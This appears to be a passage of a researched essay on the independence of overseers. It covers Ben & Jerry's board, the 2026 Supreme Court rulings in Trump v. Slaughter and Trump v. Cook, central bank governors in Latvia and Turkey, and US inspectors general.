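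The financial harm is also hard to measure. The boycott certainly cost Unilever something, but the share price doesn't show how much. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in July 2021, but as Fried and Reiter note, it published disappointing results at about the same time. The news report they cite for the fall is dated three days after the boycott announcement, and its headline attributes a 6% drop to rising commodity prices. New York's $111 million was less than 0.1% of Unilever's value of about $150 billion. Jope's departure has other explanations too. The Reuters headline that Fried and Reiter cite mentions a "GSK debacle", meaning Unilever's failed bid for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK.

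Fried also discloses that he has worked as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration linked to a dispute the paper covers. He does not say which dispute, or for which side. This is a reason to check the paper's more contestable judgments, such as its narrow reading of the historical mission, against the documents, though it doesn't refute the argument.

### Or was the board too weak?

The directors' explanation is almost the opposite of Fried and Reiter's. They argue in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief that their rights are "illusory" if they depend on Unilever policing itself. The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to an injunction against breaches, but Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's and chose its chief executive. Castel has now ruled that the directors cannot sue for the company, so in practice Unilever, the party most likely to break the agreement, decides whether Ben & Jerry's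 enforces it.

This explanation accounts for half of the "double trouble" better than Fried and Reiter's does. The directors had enough influence to get a boycott announced, which let them provoke a crisis, but they couldn't stop Unilever from transferring the business, so they ended up with the opposite of what they wanted. An enforceable veto over the transfer would at least have let Zinger's licence expire. The term limit also casts doubt on the claim that these guardians answered to nobody. Fried and Reiter reply that the limit's legality is still in dispute, and that for more than four years everyone behaved as if Unilever had no power over the directors.

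Stronger protection would not have answered the other half of their objection, though. If the directors had been able to enforce the boycott, Unilever would have faced more divestment and litigation over a policy it opposed and could not reverse. Whether that would have been a failure depends on whether the boycott was within the board's remit, which the 2000 agreement left open. With a clear right to sue in their own name, the directors could have asked a judge to settle the question when they passed their resolution in July 2020, a year before the public announcement.

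## United States independent agencies and the end of for-cause protection

Unlike Ben & Jerry's independent directors, who relied on a contract to protect their seats, many American regulators relied on statutes that let the President dismiss them only for cause. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the best known of these limits 6–3, in a case that FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter had brought over her dismissal.

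### How Congress designed an independent agency

Congress created the first modern independent agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887, as the railroads were gaining economic power. The FTC followed in 1914 with much the same design. The President nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Until 2026, the President could dismiss them only for cause, such as neglect of duty.

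Because the agency had several commissioners, a President could not take it over by replacing one person. The limit on party membership was meant to stop the party in power from using the agency to punish enemies and favour allies. Long terms gave commissioners time to become experts, and staggering them kept policy fairly steady from one President to the next. If nobody left early, a President would fill about three of the five seats in a four-year term.

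The limit on removal kept the other features working, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in her dissent. A President who can dismiss commissioners at will can get around the party limit by firing everyone from the other party, end any term early, or keep firing people until only the chair is left.

Much of this happened at the FTC, which had three Democrats and two Republicans in January 2025. President Trump named a new chair, and the old one resigned, as is customary, which left two members from each party. In March he dismissed both remaining Democrats, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He had nominated Slaughter in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously. In his letter dismissing her, he wrote that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and he did not accuse her of wrongdoing. By the time the court ruled, only two of the five seats were filled.

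### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Slaughter*

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the President could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and it described his power to remove executive officers in sweeping terms. Seven years later, Franklin Roosevelt tried to use that power on William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who opposed much of what Roosevelt wanted the agency to do. Humphrey refused to resign, so Roosevelt fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

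In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It reasoned that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", closer to making laws and judging cases than to carrying out the President's orders. The court said that such an agency needed independence, and that someone who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon" to resist that person's will.

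Humphrey himself was hardly a neutral expert. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in Slaughter's case, pointed out that Humphrey was a former congressman with close links to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. The case that protected independent regulators for 90 years began when a President replaced a loyalist of the other party.

Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same model, but the court gradually narrowed the ruling that supported them. In 1988 it upheld removal protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials, but conceded that the FTC's powers would now count as at least partly executive. In 2010 it rejected a structure in which officials removable only for cause supervised others with the same protection.

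In *Seila Law*, the 2020 case, the court held that the President must be able to dismiss the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Three justices in the majority suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the bureau into a commission. In 2021, in *Collins v. Yellen*, the court applied the same rule to the single director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency. A commission still looked like the safe choice for a legislature that wanted an independent regulator, and lower courts relied on this when they ruled for Slaughter.

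### What the justices disagreed about

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the Constitution's first words about the presidency, which give "the executive Power" to one person. The framers rejected an executive council partly because its members could shift blame to one another, and they wanted voters to know who was responsible. One person cannot carry out all the laws, so the President needs subordinates. If they could use his power against his wishes and keep their jobs, he would no longer be responsible for what they did with it. Roberts concluded that the President must therefore be able to dismiss them at will.

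Roberts cited the first Congress, which created three executive departments in 1789 using language that assumed the President could remove their heads. He then applied the principle to the FTC. The court had already classed the FTC's main powers, including deciding cases in-house, as executive. The majority overruled anything that was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

The dissenters replied that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. Alexander Hamilton, arguing for ratification, wrote that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. In the dissenters' reading, the 1789 Congress settled whether the President had a removal power but did not consider whether a statute could limit it. Congress had been limiting it for 140 years since the railroad commission, and more than a dozen Presidents had accepted these limits without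 vetoing any of the laws that imposed them.

Roberts answered that Hamilton may have meant "replace" and by 1793 was describing removal as part of the President's power. Long practice had not stopped the court in 1983 from striking down a procedure that Congress had written into nearly 300 provisions. Neither side's historical evidence seems strong enough to settle the case alone. Much depends on whether one accepts the majority's theory that executive power cannot be shared out, and on how much weight a 90-year-old precedent deserves.

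The court removed the commissioners' for-cause protection but left the FTC's powers intact, and that remedy may matter as much as the theory behind it. Sotomayor asked why, if the FTC had acquired too much power since 1935, the court did not cut back the added powers instead. Gorsuch agreed with the result but shared some of this worry. Congress may have given these agencies so much authority to write rules and judge disputes only because the President did not control them. Now that he does, Congress would probably need a two-thirds majority in both houses to take the powers back over his veto.

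A legislature that wants an agency to hold certain powers only while it is independent could say so in the statute, and provide that those powers lapse if a court strikes down the for-cause protection. The majority's discussion of remedies suggests that courts would consider Congress's preference, although no court has yet tested such a clause for an agency like the FTC.

### Which offices the ruling covers

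The decision directly concerns only FTC commissioners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), dozens of other agencies have similar provisions, which now look vulnerable. The majority did not fully define executive power, but it held that an agency uses it whenever it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. A federal AI regulator that could block a release would almost certainly meet that test.

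| Office | Position after the ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FTC commissioners | Removable at will | The court decided their case |
| Members of similar commissions, such as those for nuclear power, energy and product safety | Probably removable at will | Their powers resemble the FTC's |
| Federal Reserve governors | Still removable only for cause | The court upheld their protection the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* |
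| Judges of the Tax Court and Court of Federal Claims | Undecided | The majority left the question for another case |
| Lower-ranking officers and career civil servants | Undecided | Older rulings protect some of them, but the new reasoning may extend to them |
| Members of bodies that only investigate and inform Congress | Protection may survive | Such bodies may have no executive power |

The exceptions are hard to fit into one theory. Sotomayor observed that the Federal Reserve can seek fines of up to $1 million a day, which looks like the kind of power for which FTC commissioners lost their protection. The majority relied on history, because the early national banks also operated without full presidential control. That history supports an exception for the Federal Reserve, but it gives Congress little guidance about a new agency with no eighteenth-century precedent.

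The status of lower officials affects many more people. At the hearing, the government's lawyer did not deny that his argument extended to them. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad". The newspaper reported that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported that an appeals court was due in the autumn of 2026 to consider the dismissal of two immigration judges.

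### Accountability against insulation

The case for removal at will is that voters can dismiss a President but not a commissioner, as Rogers (2026) notes in *The executive branch needs an executive*. If a commissioner makes a bad rule and no elected official can replace her, voters have no obvious way to correct it. A new President may also find that officials chosen by his defeated opponent are blocking the programme he was elected to carry out. President Ulysses Grant asked how officials were likely to serve an administration "which they know does not trust them".

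Roberts added that insulation from the President does not remove politics. Congress still controls an agency's budget and can call its leaders to hearings, so officials who fear the President less may listen more to members of Congress. He quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, in support. This is a good objection to the idea that independent agencies are run by experts guided only by evidence, but a weaker one to the idea that two competing political masters are safer than one.

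Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, overstates the case by describing the old commissioners as having "no meaningful check on their power". Courts could overturn their decisions, Congress could cut their budget, and the President chose the chair and could remove a commissioner who neglected her duties.

The opposing argument is that fear of dismissal can distort a commissioner's judgment. The FTC mostly regulates companies rather than the President, but he may care a great deal about which companies it pursues. A commissioner who expects to be fired for suing one of his supporters has a reason to conclude that the evidence is weak.

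Central control also lets a White House use several agencies against one target. Gorsuch imagined a business out of favour with the White House that survives an investigation by the communications regulator, only for the FTC to outlaw one of its trade practices and a third agency to bring a case against it. Such a campaign would have been harder for an administration to coordinate when separate commissions held these powers.

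Each side is most convincing about a different kind of decision. How strict consumer protection should be in general is a political question, and voters have a fair claim to change the answer. Whether a particular company broke an existing rule is closer to a judge's question, and the President's wishes should not affect the answer. The same is true of cases before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal and so regularly decides whether the government itself acted lawfully.

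Elections are also a blunt way to correct this second kind of decision. A voter has one vote every four years to judge everything a President does, and a second-term President cannot run again. One possible compromise is to let removable officials set policy and move individual cases to a separate tribunal whose members have secure tenure. The majority's reservation about the Tax Court leaves some room for this, though how much is unclear.

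### Does removal protection change what agencies decide?

Both sides treat for-cause protection as very important, but there is surprisingly little evidence about its effects. The justices argued mainly from history and constitutional structure. Sotomayor acknowledged that neither she nor the majority knew for certain whether ending the protection would bring better accountability or more abuse.

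The FTC's record suggests that for-cause protection had limits. The agency's priorities shifted noticeably between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, even though the statute protected its commissioners throughout. Presidents could already influence policy by naming the chair, filling vacancies and shaping the budget, so removal at will may change an agency's general direction less than its supporters and critics expect. But these shifts are weak evidence about individual cases, where a commissioner afraid of being removed could drop an investigation without anyone outside the agency noticing.

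A second comparison is with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Election Commission, whose statutes have never limited removal. Gorsuch noted that both generally operated independently until now. Custom may have been the main reason. It is equally possible that everyone assumed the legal protection existed, as judges did for the SEC, in which case we can learn almost nothing from the comparison about the effect of ending that protection.

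A before-and-after study around June 2026 would have its own problem, because commissioners could see more than a year before the final ruling that their protection might not hold. Trump had been dismissing protected officials since the start of his second term, dozens of them according to the Congressional Research Service, and members of at least eight agencies sued. In 2025 the Supreme Court let the dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the National Labor Relations Board, take effect while her case continued, and indicated that the government would probably win.

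### What has happened since the ruling

On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Wilcox's appeal (Kruzel, 2026, *US Supreme Court will not review Trump’s firing of labor board member*). This left in place a divided appeals court ruling that allowed her dismissal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*. The refusal ended her attempt to get the job back, but it did not settle the law for every other commission.

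The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the dissenters listed among the agencies likely to lose their independence, has been rewriting important safety rules. On 2 July 2026, Rowe reported in *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible* that the commission had proposed dropping the requirement that radiation exposure be "as low as is reasonably achievable". The commission said the public would still be adequately protected. It also proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing to carry out a presidential order to encourage new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

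The commission must have started work on the radiation proposal before the ruling, because the proposal appeared only three days afterward. The timing therefore does not support treating these proposals as the ruling's first results. Still, an agency designed for independence was carrying out the President's policy. Fear of dismissal may have contributed, and so may agreement with the policy or the White House's other means of control. One of those means is review of major regulations, which Trump extended to many independent agencies in 2025.

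Control over staff is also growing. A 2026 rule placed tens of thousands more federal jobs, including some in independent agencies, in a category without the usual protection against dismissal. In *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn expects changes of president to bring sharper policy swings, which staggered terms were meant to prevent.

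### Safeguards without secure tenure

Congress can still make it harder for an agency to act on the President's instructions alone. It can require a quorum, which would let the Senate stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm nominees. It can also require more than a simple majority for important votes. The Congressional Research Service notes that on a commission with a narrow party majority, the majority would then need at least one vote from the minority.

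These rules share a weakness. The President can dismiss the minority members, and if the agency then lacks the votes to act, it does nothing. Inaction protects people from a regulator that might persecute them, but it doesn't help when a regulator ignores a danger. It may make that problem worse, because a President who wanted less enforcement could get it by leaving seats empty.

Courts can also cancel a bad order much more easily than they can make a reluctant agency open an investigation. Companies can challenge a rule that exceeds the agency's authority or that skipped the procedures Congress requires, and some can insist on a jury trial before paying a penalty. But judges generally let the executive decide which lawbreakers to pursue. Litigation is also expensive, and Gorsuch worried about people who could not afford to fight several agencies at once.

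The majority accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to assist with its own work, and it distinguished gathering information from suing people. Congress might therefore be able to give secure tenure to officials who investigate an industry and report publicly to Congress, provided that someone else handles enforcement. These officials could publish their findings without fear that the President would fire them, but they would depend on him or Congress to act on those findings.

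State regulators offer a different kind of protection because the President cannot dismiss them. In September 2026, Indiana became the 41st state to take over the regulation of radioactive materials under an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to a release republished by Newsroom America. The state now oversees about 213 licences used in hospitals, universities and industry. Nuclear reactors remain a federal responsibility, so states cannot make up for weaker federal supervision of them. Where states do have authority, they can act even if a federal agency has decided not to, at least until Congress passes a law to stop them.

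## Central bank governors: legal protection and actual dismissals

The governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, kept their for-cause protection on the day FTC commissioners lost theirs. Many other governments restrict their own power to dismiss the people who set interest rates. A central banker mostly runs a policy rather than checking someone else's organisation, but she faces the same difficulty as an overseer, because a government that dislikes her decisions may look for a way to replace her. Economists have counted changes of governor in more than a hundred countries, so there is far more evidence on central banks than on company boards.

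### Why governments restrict themselves

A cut in interest rates makes borrowing cheaper and tends to raise employment fairly soon, while any inflation it causes comes later. A government close to an election therefore has a reason to want the cut.

During the American Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. It responded by setting up a national bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders, as the U.S. Supreme Court majority recounted in *Trump v. Cook*. Alexander Hamilton wanted the next national bank to have private directors too, so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". He thought that even a suspicion of political control would damage the bank's credit.

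Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, and Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, showed that the problem arises even when everyone understands the government's motives. In a simple version of the argument, workers and employers agree wages on the basis of the inflation they expect, πᵉ. If actual inflation, π, turns out higher, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and employment rises. The government values each point of surprise at b but also dislikes inflation, so it maximises

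b(π − πᵉ) − ½aπ².

Once wage contracts are in place, its best choice is π = b/a. Workers can predict this, so they expect inflation of b/a and ask for wages to match. Because the inflation is expected, it creates no extra jobs. With a = 1 and b = 4, the country gets 4% inflation and a payoff of −8. If people believed a promise of zero inflation, keeping it would bring a payoff of 0 and breaking it would bring 8, so they have no reason to believe it.

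A governor who puts no weight on b can make the promise credibly, but only while the government cannot replace her with someone who does. Doubtful legal protection may achieve very little, because the public has to believe her job is secure.

### The allegation against Lisa Cook

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021 she had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence to get better loan terms. President Biden appointed her to the Federal Reserve in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038.

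President Trump called for Lisa Cook's resignation less than half an hour after Pulte's post. Five days later he wrote to her that he had "reason to believe" she might have made false statements, and declared her removed. No President had tried to dismiss a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years. Cook denies the allegation, and prosecutors had brought no charges by mid-October 2026, according to Rugaber's *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). Trump had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and Cook called the allegation a "manufactured pretext" in a statement quoted in Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception*.

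She sued within days. In September 2025 a district judge held that only a governor's conduct in office could be cause for removal, and that Trump had violated her right to a hearing. The judge's injunction kept her in her job during the lawsuit, and the government asked the Supreme Court to lift it.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The government argued that judges could not review the President's view of what counts as cause. It said that if they could, any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence would qualify as cause. It also argued that a court could not keep a dismissed governor in office while her case continued. Five justices rejected all three arguments. They held that cause sets "a substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

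The same five justices also rejected Cook's definition, which covered only poor performance in office and ineligibility for the post. This weakened her position, since the district judge had ruled for her partly because the mortgages predated her appointment. Serious private misconduct before taking office may now be enough for removal. The majority left open whether the alleged false statements would qualify and whether she had made them. The mortgage documents were not in the court record.

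The ruling on interim protection probably helped Cook most, because an official who is removed and wins her case several years later may collect back pay, but someone else will have voted in her place. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) contrasts her case with those of Rebecca Slaughter and Gwynne Wilcox, whose dismissals the court allowed to take effect while they sued.

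The majority also declared the Federal Reserve's for-cause protection constitutional, although the government had not challenged it. Justice Clarence Thomas would have struck it down if he had needed to decide the question. He pointed out that the early national banks did not regulate other banks or officially set monetary policy, so they are a poor precedent for a board that regulates much of the economy. He also thought that apparent mortgage fraud was plainly cause for removal and that the statute required no hearing.

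Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked how history could support both a categorical rule for the FTC and an exception for the Federal Reserve. The majority spent only a few paragraphs on this and did not really answer her. Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave a more practical reply. If the court had left the question open, he wrote, people might have wondered whether the President could immediately dismiss several governors at will, and that uncertainty could have caused economic turmoil. The majority limited the exception by warning that it was not approving any new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy, so Congress cannot safely protect another regulator by placing it inside the Federal Reserve.

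### Why procedure protected Cook before the facts did

A judge can decide from a few letters whether Cook received notice and a chance to reply. To decide whether she committed fraud, he needs the loan documents, evidence of her intent and probably witnesses. At this early stage, Cook only had to show that she was likely to win on one sufficient ground, and the lack of a hearing was the easiest to establish.

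The rule also determined who held the office while the facts were unknown. Cook stayed because the majority treated her removal as void. If the law had treated the dismissal as valid until someone disproved the allegation, the same lack of evidence would have kept her out of office.

This protection is temporary, and Trump said on the day of the ruling that he had lost on procedure and would act again. But Cook has kept her vote through more than a year of interest-rate decisions. A proper hearing also requires the President to commit to specific charges and evidence, which a court can then examine.

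The Supreme Court was responsible for part of that year-long delay. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, complained that the Court had held up the lower courts for nine months by not ruling promptly in the autumn of 2025. He argued that the district court might otherwise have settled the facts by then. The criticism is reasonable, and with a quicker ruling other governors would also have known sooner whether they could be dismissed in the same way.

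### The second attempt

The majority interpreted the injunction as blocking only the August 2025 letter, which left Trump free to try again to dismiss Cook. Barrett thought the injunction's wording barred any dismissal over the mortgages. On 9 October 2026 Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" and said Cook "shall" attend a White House hearing on 5 November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026). President Taft also convened a "committee of inquiry" before dismissing two customs officials, which the majority had mentioned as an example of more process than the law requires.

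The three members of the committee of inquiry into Lisa Cook are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he chose to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for Labor Secretary. Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, called the committee "demonstrably biased". Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026) reports that both sides asked the district judge on 6 November to pause the lawsuit.

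On 17 November Lowell released a letter declining to take part in what he called an unfair hearing. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that officials had already threatened to proceed without Cook and to draw "adverse inferences" from her absence. The hearing's new date is 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). Cook was still a governor in early December.

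Her refusal to attend is risky because the Supreme Court required only a modest hearing and did not say that the people who hear her must be impartial. If the law requires no more than that, she may be giving up the argument that has protected her so far. But attending would lend some credibility to a committee that she believes has already decided.

### The European rule and the Rimšēvičs case

The European Union allows removal on narrower grounds, and a court outside the governor's country enforces the rule. Article 14.2 of the statute of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks gives each national governor a term of at least five years. A government may remove a governor only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for doing the job.

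Both the governor and the ECB's Governing Council, which sets interest rates for the euro area, can challenge a removal directly before the EU Court of Justice. Smits (2020), in *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*, points out that because the Council can also sue, the protection does not depend on the governor's willingness to contest the removal. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had no comparable body to defend them.

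The first judgment under the rule came from a case that began in February 2018, when Latvia's anti-corruption office arrested the governor of the country's central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, on suspicion of seeking and accepting a bribe in 2013 to use his influence for a private bank. After releasing him, the office banned him from acting as governor and from leaving Latvia without permission. He was a member of the ECB's Governing Council, which mostly meets in Frankfurt. A court in Riga rejected his appeal within four days. He and the ECB then both sued Latvia at the EU court.

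Latvia replied that it had not dismissed the governor, because only its parliament could do that, and that the ban was a temporary measure in a criminal investigation. On 26 February 2019 the court disagreed. If temporary bans were exempt from review, a government could impose one after another. Latvian law allowed this one to last 22 months, which might have covered the rest of the governor's term. Magnum's retroactive term limit at Ben & Jerry's raised a similar problem.

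The judges asked whether there were "sufficient indications" that Rimšēvičs had committed serious misconduct, without deciding whether he was guilty. They accepted that a government may sometimes need to suspend a governor to stop him obstructing an investigation. Latvia at first refused to share its file, and the 44 documents it eventually produced contained no evidence that met the test, as *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019) explains. The court annulled the ban directly. Its Advocate General, who advises the judges, had recommended only declaring Latvia in breach, which would have left Latvia to lift the ban.

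Rimšēvičs went back to voting on the Governing Council and served until his term ended that December. In 2023 a Latvian court sentenced him to six years in prison for taking bribes, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Łotwa* (2026). Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the sentence on 1 September 2026 and that he still denies the charges.

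The EU court therefore restored a governor whom two Latvian courts have since found guilty. That is a real drawback of the rule, though Latvia could probably have avoided it. The standard of proof was modest, and if the government had decent evidence of bribery in 2019, it had every opportunity to present some. Without a requirement to show evidence, any prosecutor in a euro-area country could remove a member of the Governing Council by making an accusation.

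During the dispute, the European rule protected Latvia's governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, less well than the injunction has protected Lisa Cook. He was out of office for a year. In July 2018 the court ordered Latvia to let him name an alternate for the Governing Council, but this mainly protected the ECB's voting arrangements.

### Turkey's three dismissals

In Turkey's case, a fixed term gave central bank governors little protection because the President controlled the rules. A 2018 decree shortened the governor's term from five years to four and gave the President the power to appoint the governor. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who maintains that high interest rates cause inflation, then dismissed three governors in less than two years.

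| Governor and date of dismissal | Interest rate at the time | Initial market reaction | What the successor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya, 6 July 2019 | 24% | The lira fell about 2% | Cut the rate to 19.75% within three weeks |
| Murat Uysal, 7 November 2020 | 10.25% | The lira rose about 5% | Raised the rate to 15% within two weeks |
| Naci Ağbal, 20 March 2021 | 19% | The lira fell as much as 15% and ended the day about 8% down; shares fell nearly 10% | Held the rate until September, then cut it to 14% by December |

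The dismissal decrees gave no reasons, so a court had no stated cause to examine. Erdoğan said publicly that Çetinkaya had failed to cut rates when told to. He dismissed Ağbal two days after Ağbal raised rates by two percentage points. The lira lost about 44% of its dollar value over 2021, and annual inflation rose from about 16% in the month of Ağbal's dismissal to about 85% in October 2022.

Investors seem to have cared mostly about what the next governor would do. They welcomed Uysal's departure because they expected Ağbal to raise rates, although some of the lira's rise may have come from the resignation that same weekend of the finance minister, Erdoğan's son-in-law. *Do Markets Care about Central Bank Governor Changes?* (Moser and Dreher, 2010) provides more systematic evidence. It examines daily prices in 20 emerging markets and finds that, on average, currencies, shares and government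 bonds did worse when a government announced a change of governor.

A falling currency raises C, the cost of acting in the earlier model, but it can deter a dismissal only if the President expects the fall and cares about it. Dismissing Çetinkaya had done Erdoğan little harm, and investors had welcomed Uysal's dismissal, so he may have underestimated the reaction to dismissing Ağbal. Ağbal was not reinstated despite that reaction.

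American markets moved little when Trump announced Cook's dismissal, plausibly because investors expected the courts to block it. If so, strong legal protection can weaken market reactions as a warning, because investors who trust the judges have less reason to sell. Fear of market turmoil still helped Cook indirectly, since it was one of Kavanaugh's reasons for settling the Federal Reserve's status at once.

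### What the turnover data show

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared central bank governors' legal protection with their actual tenure. They scored central bank laws in up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score covered the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal, the bank's goals, its control over policy and the limits on its lending to the government. They also calculated the average number of times a year each country changed its governor. Argentina's rate was 0.93, so its governors lasted about 13 months on average.

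In industrial countries, stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence had no such relationship with inflation, but the turnover of central bank governors was strongly correlated with it. This suggests that where governments do not reliably follow the law, how long governors actually stay in office is a better measure of independence than the statute.

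Inflation may itself cause dismissals. When prices rise rapidly, the governor is easy to blame, and the government may also replace him for doing the job badly. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan (2008) tested this in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?*, using data on governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. The estimated chance that a governor would leave in a given year rose with the share of the term already served, political instability, elections and inflation.

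They then re-examined whether turnover explains differences in inflation between countries. To separate the two directions of causation, they used instrumental variables, which are factors thought to affect turnover without directly affecting inflation. In most of their models, turnover no longer had a statistically significant effect. This makes the simple correlation very weak evidence that protecting governors lowers inflation. It doesn't prove that dismissals are harmless, because good instruments are hard to find. Political instability, for instance, can shorten a governor's tenure and also raise inflation in other ways.

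Turkey has dismissed central bank governors both before and after economic trouble. Uysal lost his job after the lira had fallen by roughly 30% in a year, and Ağbal lost his before the worst of the inflation. A turnover rate counts the two dismissals identically.

Carola Binder (2021) measured political pressure directly in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, using analysts' regular country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 onwards. In an average year, about a tenth of the banks faced reported pressure, nearly always to loosen policy, and often where the law gave them considerable independence. Pressure was associated with higher inflation afterwards, though analysts may be more likely to notice pressure when the economy is already in trouble.

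For *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel used archival records to count meetings and calls between Presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. To estimate the causal effect of pressure unrelated to the economy's needs, he used Richard Nixon's well-documented campaign for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election. He found that such pressure raised prices substantially and persistently without clearly raising output. The estimate depends heavily on one President, but it is relevant here because Fed governors had for-cause protection throughout his presidency.

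### Why written and actual tenure diverge

A government can get rid of a governor without using the removal clause. It may persuade her to resign, in which case no court examines the cause, or change the law before dismissing her, as Turkey's government did. It can also make the job unpleasant. Earlier in 2026 the Justice Department sought to investigate Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, over his testimony about a building renovation. Rugaber reports that a judge threw out the subpoenas and the department later dropped the case. Such an investigation takes up a governor's time and money and harms her reputation even if she is never in danger of dismissal.

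Long tenure can be misleading too. A governor who always cuts rates when the President asks will probably finish her term, and she will appear in the turnover data as independent, just like a governor whom the law protects well. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find occasions when a governor went against the government's wishes and see whether she kept her job.

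## Inspectors general: overseers who can report but not stop

An American inspector general checks a federal agency from the inside but can only find out what went wrong and tell other people, whereas a central bank governor can vote to raise interest rates against a President's wishes. Congress created the first dozen inspector general posts under the Inspector General Act of 1978, and by July 2026 there were 70 under various statutes. The President appoints half of them with the Senate's consent, including those at the Cabinet departments, and agency heads appoint the other half.

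### What an inspector general can do

The 1978 Act was meant to fix a conflict of interest. Auditors who work for the person running a programme have a reason to go easy on it, and a Senate committee wanted to separate the two roles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Inspectors general therefore hire their own staff, and an agency head cannot block their inquiries except, in some cases, for national security reasons.

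An inspector general audits an agency's programmes to check whether they follow the law and achieve what Congress funded them to do. The inspector also investigates people, such as employees or contractors suspected of fraud. For both, the inspector has a right to the agency's records and can subpoena documents.

Twice a year, the inspector general sends the agency head a report of her findings, which the head must pass to Congress within 30 days. The head may add comments but cannot alter the text. If the inspector finds a particularly serious problem, she reports it to the head at once, and the head has seven days to forward that report to Congress. Most inspectors must also publish each audit on their website within three days of finishing it.

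An inspector general cannot halt a programme or dismiss the official in charge. An audit ends in recommendations, which the agency need not follow. If an investigation turns up evidence of a crime, the inspector refers it to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute.

### How the notice rule developed

The President can dismiss the inspectors he appoints, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not limit his reasons. But he must write to both houses of Congress at least 30 days beforehand and give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". This gives inspectors more protection than officials who serve at will, but less than those removable only for cause. A few inspectors are better protected. Removing the Capitol Police inspector, for example, requires a unanimous vote of the board that oversees the force.

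Under the original, weaker rule, a President had to tell Congress his reasons for removing an inspector general, but not in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). On the day he took office in January 1981, Ronald Reagan removed all 15 confirmed and acting inspectors general. Members of both parties objected. L. H. Fountain, who chaired the House committee responsible, said the worst damage came from the perception that inspectors were ordinary political appointees who leave with each administration. Reagan then renominated five of them, and the controversy faded. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) describes no resulting change in the law, but it became the custom, until 2025, for inspectors to keep their posts when a new President arrived.

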